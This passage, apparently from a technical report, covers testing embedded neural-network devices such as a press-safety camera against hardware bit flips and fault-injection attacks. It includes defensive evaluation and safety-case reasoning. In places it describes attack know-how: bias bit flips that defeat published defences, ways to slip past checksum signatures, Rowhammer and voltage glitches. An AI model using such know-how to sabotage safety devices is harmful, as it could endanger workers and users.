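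Energy use is the larger drawback for a battery-powered device. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) combined a duplicated datapath with a triplicated controller and error-correcting memory in an accelerator for satellites. This reduced faulty runs by 96 per cent, but it also reduced throughput by 48 per cent and energy efficiency by 53 per cent, so each inference needed about twice the energy. The operator can switch the duplication off for less critical tasks, which reduces the losses in throughput and energy efficiency to 5 and 11 per cent. According to *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026), duplication slowed another accelerator by 20 to 132 per cent, while tailored checks that detected over 98 per cent of errors had an average overhead of 3.55 per cent.

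A maker can also copy only the most important data. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) protected selected sign bits and then attacked the networks with up to ten bit flips chosen by gradient search. With about 1 per cent of the parameters protected, ResNet-18 lost no accuracy, compared with 89 points without protection. MobileNet-V2, a network designed for small devices, still lost 44 points.

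### Fault-aware training

Developers can also prepare the network for hardware faults by simulating them during training. This lengthens training but uses no extra memory, time or energy on the device. It does not detect or repair faults, so a damaged model continues to run unnoticed, and it helps least when a high-order bit flips.

Tests should use different faults from those used in training, or the result may show only that the network has learned to cope with one pattern. Ma and Bloom trained with blocks of missing or sign-reversed weights and tested with real bit flips. They also measured each part of their protection separately. Switching on the run-time repair in the same trained network removed another 23 per cent of the excess error. A manufacturer that combines several measures needs such comparisons, because a second measure adds little protection if it catches the same faults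 as the first.

### A monitor and a safe state

A separate monitor can bring the product to a safe state when something goes wrong. A watchdog timer, which restarts a processor that stops responding, costs almost nothing and catches hangs. It would not have caught the board in the proton beam that output "bird" 39 times at its normal speed. Running one extra inference per second on a stored image with a known answer might have. Limits on the product's output, such as a maximum dose for an insulin pump, work whatever the cause of the error, but they miss a wrong dose below the maximum.

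Some microcontrollers have sensors that detect abnormal voltages or clock signals. *TinyML Security* concludes that developers can do little against fault injection apart from choosing such a chip, because software protection needs too much computation.

False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. The 2023 detector by Geissler and colleagues had true negative rates of 99.6 to 99.8 per cent for individual fault types. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent, a monitor checking 20 camera images per second would raise a false alarm every 25 seconds on average. The maker can require several alarms in a row before the system reacts, but this delays the response to a real fault. A test therefore has to measure both the number of false alarms in normal use and the time from the injected fault to the safe state.

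### Two defences against flips in the biases

In the November 2026 study that exposed the weakness of high-precision tensors, Abumandour and colleagues also tested two published defences. One was range restriction, which they added to their six convolutional networks before repeating the attack with the same flips. The success rate did not change on any network. In 91 per cent of the activation layers, the limits were the smallest and largest values the 8-bit format allows. A flip in a high-order bias bit pushes a whole channel to one of these limits for every input, and range restriction leaves it there.

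Stricter limits, set separately for each channel and applied after every operation, helped only ResNet50, where the attack's success rate fell from 89.8 to 66.5 per cent. On the other five networks, the rate was still at least 96.8 per cent.

The other defence, Aegis, adds small classifiers along the network and takes each answer from a randomly chosen one, so that a fault in a late layer affects only some of the answers. With Aegis in place, the gradient-guided attack of Rakin and colleagues needed up to 38 times as many bit flips. *ObfusBFA* (2025) found that two attacks aimed at producing specific wrong answers succeeded against Aegis in only 6.3 and 19.9 per cent of cases.

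Aegis raised the median number of bias flips needed to reduce ResNet18 to guessing only from 4 to 6, and every attack run still succeeded. Most of the targeted biases are in the first layers, which feed at least eight of the nine possible exits, so the exits fail together. When Abumandour and colleagues trained the extra classifiers on the flips used in the attack, the median rose to 10, but 99 per cent of attack runs still succeeded.

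*ObfusBFA* inserts random dummy operations so that an attacker's chosen flips land in random places. Abumandour and colleagues did not test this defense, but they argue that it would not stop their attack, which can use a flip anywhere in a sensitive tensor.

### Choosing faults with the protection in mind

There is strong evidence that these measures work against random faults, and a small chip can usually run checksums and checks inside the multiplication. A maker concerned only with radiation can use coverage measured on random faults if the tests included the biases, the code and the data the protection relies on.

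If a product has to withstand attacks, the evaluator should also test the protected system using faults chosen with knowledge of the protection. The evaluator should not credit a defence with coverage measured only on random faults or, as the results for Aegis show, only against an older attack.

Li and colleagues partly tested their signatures against an attacker who knows the method. Such an attacker can add flips in the opposite direction so that the sum of a group stays the same. This greatly reduced detection when the groups were made of neighbouring weights, but secretly shuffling the weights among the groups restored it. The attacker can also avoid the top bits, but then needs about 30 flips instead of 10. *SANAI* reports that an attacker who knew its code needed 23 times as many errors to do the same damage. Both defences depend on a secret key, so the evaluator also has to consider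 whether someone with physical access to the device could read it out.

Both also protect weights, so neither result covers attacks on the biases.

The evaluator should also count the alarms that an attack triggers. If an entrance camera restarts after every detected fault, an attacker who cannot make it misidentify a face may still be able to keep it out of service with repeated pulses.

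## From test results to a decision to deploy

When testing ends, the maker has a critical fault rate, a list of the most harmful bit flips, a score for the easiest attack and a count of false alarms. The maker compares these results with limits to decide whether the product can go on sale. It should write down the limits before testing, because a team that has just measured a rate of 0.8 per cent can easily persuade itself that 1 per cent is acceptable.

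### Limits based on harm

Accuracy is a poor basis for a limit. Suppose a camera monitors the tools of a metal press, and a model classifies each image as "hand" or "clear". The model is right on 99.5 per cent of a test set in which 2 per cent of the images show a hand. If a bit flip makes it always output "clear", accuracy falls only to 98 per cent, although the camera no longer protects anyone. A flip that makes it always output "hand" lowers accuracy to 2 per cent but only stops the press.

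Hardware faults can cause mostly dangerous errors. In their traffic-camera test, Geissler and colleagues counted a wrong label as dangerous if the model mistook a road user for something less vulnerable, such as background. Faults in the network's intermediate values most often produced the label "background". Without protection, up to 78 per cent of the errors from these faults were dangerous, compared with up to 41 per cent of those from faults in the weights.

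Their safety case adds up the risk over all types of fault:

risk = Σ F × [ (1 − D) + (1 − R) ] × S

F is how often the fault occurs, D is the probability that the device detects the resulting error, R is the probability that it repairs the damage, and S is the severity. With 100 faults per billion hours, 99 per cent detection, 95 per cent repair and a severity of 1, the risk is 100 × (0.01 + 0.05), or 6 dangerous outcomes per billion hours.

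Machine builders derive the acceptable failure rate from whether an injury would be permanent, whether someone reaches into the danger zone more often than every 15 minutes, and whether that person could get out of the way. The German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, IFA (2017), explains these criteria in its guide to ISO 13849. A press that a worker loads by hand requires performance level e, the strictest, because the injury would be permanent and the worker reaches in more often than every 15 minutes and could hardly ever get out of the way.

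The international standard for mechanical presses, in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Machine Tools Safety* (2023), sets the same level for a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the press when a hand interrupts one. It also requires Category 4, which means that neither a single fault nor a build-up of undetected faults may disable the protection.

### A camera that stops a press

The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS is developing an AI camera that detects people in production cells and is meant to outperform light barriers. The closest certified product is a table saw that lowers its blade when an AI camera system detects an approaching hand. According to its maker, Altendorf (2022), the system had to detect hands reliably enough, cope with hands moving at up to 2 metres per second and reach performance level c to be certified.

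The saw passed, but IFA (2024) classified the camera as an assistance system, not a protective device. A protective device would have to be proven to recognise every hand in every work situation, which IFA considers impossible for machine learning. The ordinary blade guard therefore has to stay. Fault testing cannot provide the missing proof, because a model might miss a hand even without a hardware fault.

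A press maker should expect the same answer. The camera could work beside a light curtain, perhaps at the saw's level c, but it could not replace the curtain at level e. The limit for random faults depends heavily on which role the camera has. In this invented example, the model occupies 8 megabits of memory with 200 flips per megabit per billion hours, or 1,600 flips per billion hours. IFA's guide adds up the failure rates of all the parts that carry out a safety function, so the maker allots the model's memory only a tenth of the total allowed failure rate.

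| | Camera beside a light curtain | Camera instead of a light curtain |
|---|---|---|
| Performance level | c, under 3,000 FIT | e, under 100 FIT |
| Limit for the model's memory | 300 FIT | 10 FIT |
| Highest critical fault rate | 19% | 0.6% |
| One critical flip that nothing detects | Acceptable within the rate | Blocks deployment |
| No proof that the model recognises every hand | Acceptable | Blocks deployment |

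A limit of 19 per cent would accept an extremely fragile network. A maker has little reason to use this looser limit, because protecting the biases can often cut the critical fault rate with little overhead. The rest of the example therefore uses 0.6 per cent in both roles.

The critical outcome is that the press does not stop before a hand reaches the tools. If the hand enters the camera's view 40 centimetres from the tools and moves at 2 metres per second, it reaches them in 0.2 seconds. If the press needs 0.12 seconds to stop, the camera and its computer have 0.08 seconds to send the stop signal, and a signal sent later than that is as dangerous as a wrong one. Because a flipped weight can persist for a whole shift, the tester counts it as critical if it causes this outcome in any recorded hand movement that the undamaged model handles correctly.

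The fault model covers flips in weights, biases, scales and intermediate values, clusters of neighbouring flips, and faults in registers and instructions. Testing only single flips is not enough, because hardware faults can corrupt results in other ways. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a detailed circuit simulation of a graphics processor in which most bit-flip errors in the results changed more than one bit, and other faults produced zeros or infinities. A press camera's chip is simpler, so the proportions may differ.

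The maker runs the cheapest tests first, so that a weak model goes back to its developer before anyone books a laboratory:

1. Test the undamaged model on recorded hand movements. For the saw, IFA varied skin colour, dirt, tattoos, lighting and hand position.
2. In simulation, flip every bit of the biases and scales and a random sample of the weight bits, then repeat with clusters.
3. Reproduce the worst faults and some harmless ones on the real device, add faults in registers and instructions, and measure delays.
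4. Search for the most damaging combinations, then attack several devices with voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses.
5. Mount the camera on a press, move a dummy hand towards the tools with the worst faults active, and check whether the press stops.

To guard against deliberate attacks, the maker requires the easiest successful attack to score at least 21 points, the threshold for AVA_VAN.3. Requiring a higher score would add little protection, because a saboteur in the factory has simpler ways to cause harm. An attack over the factory network is more serious, because one person could disable many presses at once.

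Any of these results would block deployment in either role:

- the upper confidence limit of the critical fault rate is above 0.6 per cent, even if the measured rate is below it;
- the camera's computer hangs and the press keeps running;
- an attack succeeds with fewer than 21 points, or over the network;
- a fault that was harmless in simulation is dangerous on the device, and nobody can explain why;
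- false stops are so frequent that workers would switch the camera off.

The maker can design the press so that a hang is not dangerous. The press standard requires a brake that engages immediately if the power fails. If the press runs only while the camera keeps sending a fresh "clear" signal, a hang stops the press, as a power cut would.

### The written argument

The maker then explains in a safety case why the results show that the press is safe enough to sell. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) names worked examples, including one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system. A maker can reuse existing argument patterns for machine-learned components instead of inventing a structure. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes AMLAS, a method that offers such patterns.

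The argument for the press could begin with the hazard, which is that the press crushes a hand. Random faults in the model's memory must not leave the press running with a hand present more than ten times per billion hours. The chip maker's radiation data give 1,600 flips in that time, and the campaign puts the critical fault rate below 0.6 per cent. That makes fewer than ten critical faults, so the limit holds for this program on this chip. The remaining risks are that the undamaged model misses a hand, and that flips occur in larger clusters than the tests covered. The light curtain protects against both unless someone can reach around it.

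*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar machines, warns against adding up pieces of evidence without checking whether they share assumptions. In the press example, the result depends on the chip maker's flip rate. If that rate is ten times too low, a larger simulation will not reveal the mistake.

To repeat the tests, an outside assessor needs the program, inputs and totals from the test report, as well as the compiler version and settings, the chip revision and the outcome of each injection. Instructions for retraining the model cannot replace the program file. Doran trained the same digit classifier twice on the same data, and the two versions made different mistakes because the training software shuffled the data at random.

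Memon and colleagues did not preserve every detail of their proton test. They chose the input images at random without a fixed seed, so the order can't be regenerated from the program alone, although their log lists the image used for each answer it retained. They also did not record the chip's production batch. Their counting rule is still a good model for others. They counted the 39 consecutive "bird" answers as one event because all of them came from one corrupted state. Counting each answer separately would have made the board look far less reliable, and counting only crashes would have missed the event.

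### Who holds the evidence

| Company | Evidence it holds | What it usually cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Flip rates, neighbouring bits, effects of glitches and pulses | What the model does and which errors injure people |
| Model developer | Training data, number formats, sensitive parameters | The final compiler settings, the memory layout and the machine |
| Product maker | Hazards, stopping time, other safeguards, the finished program | The inside of the chip, and often of the model |

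The product maker signs the declaration of conformity, so it has to collect the remaining evidence from its suppliers. The easiest way is to require this evidence in the purchase contract, before the product maker depends on a chip whose manufacturer will not disclose the bit-flip rate. The model developer should supply a version that a tester can modify, since a locked file makes simulated fault injection impossible. If a supplier refuses, the product maker can assume the worst, for example that every flip in an undocumented memory is dangerous, or choose another supplier.

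The product and the law determine whether the maker can assess all this alone or must involve an outside body. The maker knows the design best and can repeat a test campaign overnight, but it also chooses the fault model, defines the critical outcome and loses money if the product fails. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* considers independent evaluation most important where developers choose the scenarios or interpret unclear criteria. With the saw, for example, Altendorf announced that such accidents were now almost completely preventable, but IFA tested the same system and insisted on keeping the old guard.

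An independent laboratory can check the maker's results without repeating every test. It can review the definitions, rerun a random sample of the maker's fault injections and spend the rest of its time searching for damaging faults itself. If the maker has misclassified the outcomes of 5 per cent of its injections, rerunning 60 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. The search matters more, because rerunning the maker's injections cannot reveal a kind of fault that the maker never considered.

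### When to test again

| Change | What may be different | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Which hands the model misses and which bits are critical | Undamaged model, simulation, worst faults on the device |
| Another quantisation or memory layout | The number of sensitive bits and the effect of each flip | The same, with new groups of faults |
| New compiler or settings | Instructions, addresses, merged parameters | The same, plus instruction and register faults |
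| New chip revision or memory supplier | Flip rate, direction of flips, weak positions | Measurements on the device, then all tests that rely on them |

A change to a model can affect its resistance to hardware faults even if accuracy stays the same. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) ranks number formats by their resistance to random bit flips. One-bit weights are the most resistant, followed by plain integers, integers with a shared scale, and floating-point numbers. The model needs a new test campaign even after a purely space-saving change, such as the packing of weights that Guimarães and colleagues tested.

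According to *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025), when a compiler merges steps of a network, the outputs change very slightly, usually too little to change a decision. But merging also changes the parameters' values and locations, so the list of critical bits made for the original network no longer applies.

Borrowing results from a similar product is risky because the error rate at which accuracy starts to fall can vary widely. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) cites one set of experiments in which accuracy fell sharply once one bit in ten million was wrong, and another in which it began to decline only above one in 100,000, a rate a hundred times higher.

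### Monitoring after the sale

A lack of accidents is weak evidence. A thousand presses that each run 2,000 hours a year accumulate two million hours in the first year. If none fails dangerously in that time, the maker can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate of dangerous failures is below 1,500 FIT, which is 15 times the limit for level e. Accident statistics also depend on what people count. IFA reports 177 accidents on table saws in German trade and industry from 2014 to 2017. Altendorf's *HAND GUARD* (2026) cites the accident insurers for an average of nine reportable accidents per working day, so the two figures cannot describe the same kind of accident.

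Detected bit flips are more informative because they are more frequent. At 1,600 flips per billion hours, checksums on the thousand presses should find about three a year. If they find 30, the chip maker's stated flip rate is probably wrong or the memory has a defect, and the device maker can respond before anyone is injured. The device should therefore log checksum mismatches, corrected memory errors, restarts and unexpected stops, along with the model version and chip revision.

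The saw's blade will not start until the system detects both of the operator's hands. This simple check would also suit the press. It catches a model that already fails to detect hands at start-up, for example because its copy in flash is damaged, but not a bit flip that occurs later in working memory.

Public field data on embedded models are lacking. Operators of large data centres have studied silent errors in their processors, and *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* cites several of these studies. But a server processor differs in design and workload from a camera's microcontroller. For now, makers have to rely on beam tests, simulations and their own logs.

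### Objections to mandatory testing

Most attacks on hardware need physical access, and a person standing next to a press can bridge a relay or cover the lens instead. This is a good reason to skip expensive laser tests in a supervised workshop, but a weaker one for a camera at a public entrance, where a laser pulse may attract less attention than a broken lens. Rowhammer does not need physical access, and although common tools typically flip just one bit, Zhang and colleagues cite an attack on quantised networks that needed only one critical flip on average. An attacker can also buy a device and study it at home. *The Weight of a Bit* describes a simulated attack that recovered a network's weights almost exactly by flipping signs during the calculation. Locking up a device also does not protect its memory from cosmic rays.

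Some safety layers around a model make it largely unnecessary to test the model itself. A light curtain, for example, has its own sensor and circuit and stops the press regardless of the camera's output. But a layer that only checks whether the software is running would have missed the "bird" answers in the proton test, and the memory test in that experiment covered only 0.5 per cent of the memory. Memon and colleagues recommend checking the content of the answers and using a recovery procedure that reaches the place where the error persists. To show that a layer is sufficient, the maker still has to know how the model fails, and a few dozen of the model's worst faults make a good test of the layer.

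The cost is a more serious problem. The graphics processor study used over three million hours of simulation, which no small company could afford. A model on a microcontroller needs far less, but published prices for a full evaluation are hard to find. As a rough guide, a SESIP vulnerability analysis at AVA_VAN.3 takes 35 person-days, which would cost €42,000 at an assumed €1,200 a day. That is 42 cents each for 100,000 cameras, €210 each for 200 presses and €84 each for 500 vibration sensors. A press maker can absorb this, but the sensor maker may not be able to. The law should require the test only if the sensor could hurt someone. In that case, a small company's sensor can injure people as badly as a large company's, so it makes more sense to reduce the cost than to exempt small companies. Chip makers could publish fault measurements once for all their customers, and public bodies could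 provide test software.

Finally, a test before sale becomes outdated. This objection is strong for a product that receives a new model every month, if each update requires a new certificate. But the physical measurements remain valid as long as the chip stays the same, and a computer can repeat the simulation automatically for each new version. Some products also change slowly. Altendorf, for example, announced "targeted improvements" to its saw system in April 2026, four years after certification. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes analysing the impact of each change and repeating only the tests it affects.

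### A graded scheme

These objections are strongest where a failure would do little harm, so the depth of testing should depend on the possible harm, how many people are exposed to it, and how often.

| Worst result of a model failure | Example | Tests for random faults |
|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience | Speech commands in a kitchen radio | Check that the device restarts after a hang |
| Minor injury, or serious injury that an independent safeguard prevents | Press camera beside a light curtain | Simulation and worst faults on the device, with an outside spot check |
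| Serious injury or death, with no independent safeguard | Insulin pump without a separate dose limit | Every single-bit flip in the model, physical tests on several devices, independent laboratory |

Constant exposure or a very large number of users would move a product from the second row to the third. The tests for attacks depend instead on who can reach the device. A sensor in a locked plant room needs no such tests, only its ordinary network security. A door camera needs a search for damaging bit flips and a laboratory attack, even though its failure rarely injures anyone, because strangers can reach it and may profit from disabling it. Any device that runs other people's programs in the same DRAM as the model needs a Rowhammer test, wherever it is installed.

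*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* has its own six-level scale, on which a system can rank no higher than its least well-supported safety-critical aspect. The same rule would be useful here, since a million simulated bit flips cannot make up for failing to test the device itself. The grade also has to depend on how the product is used. If a factory removed the light curtain and relied on the camera alone, the camera would move to the third row even with the same software.
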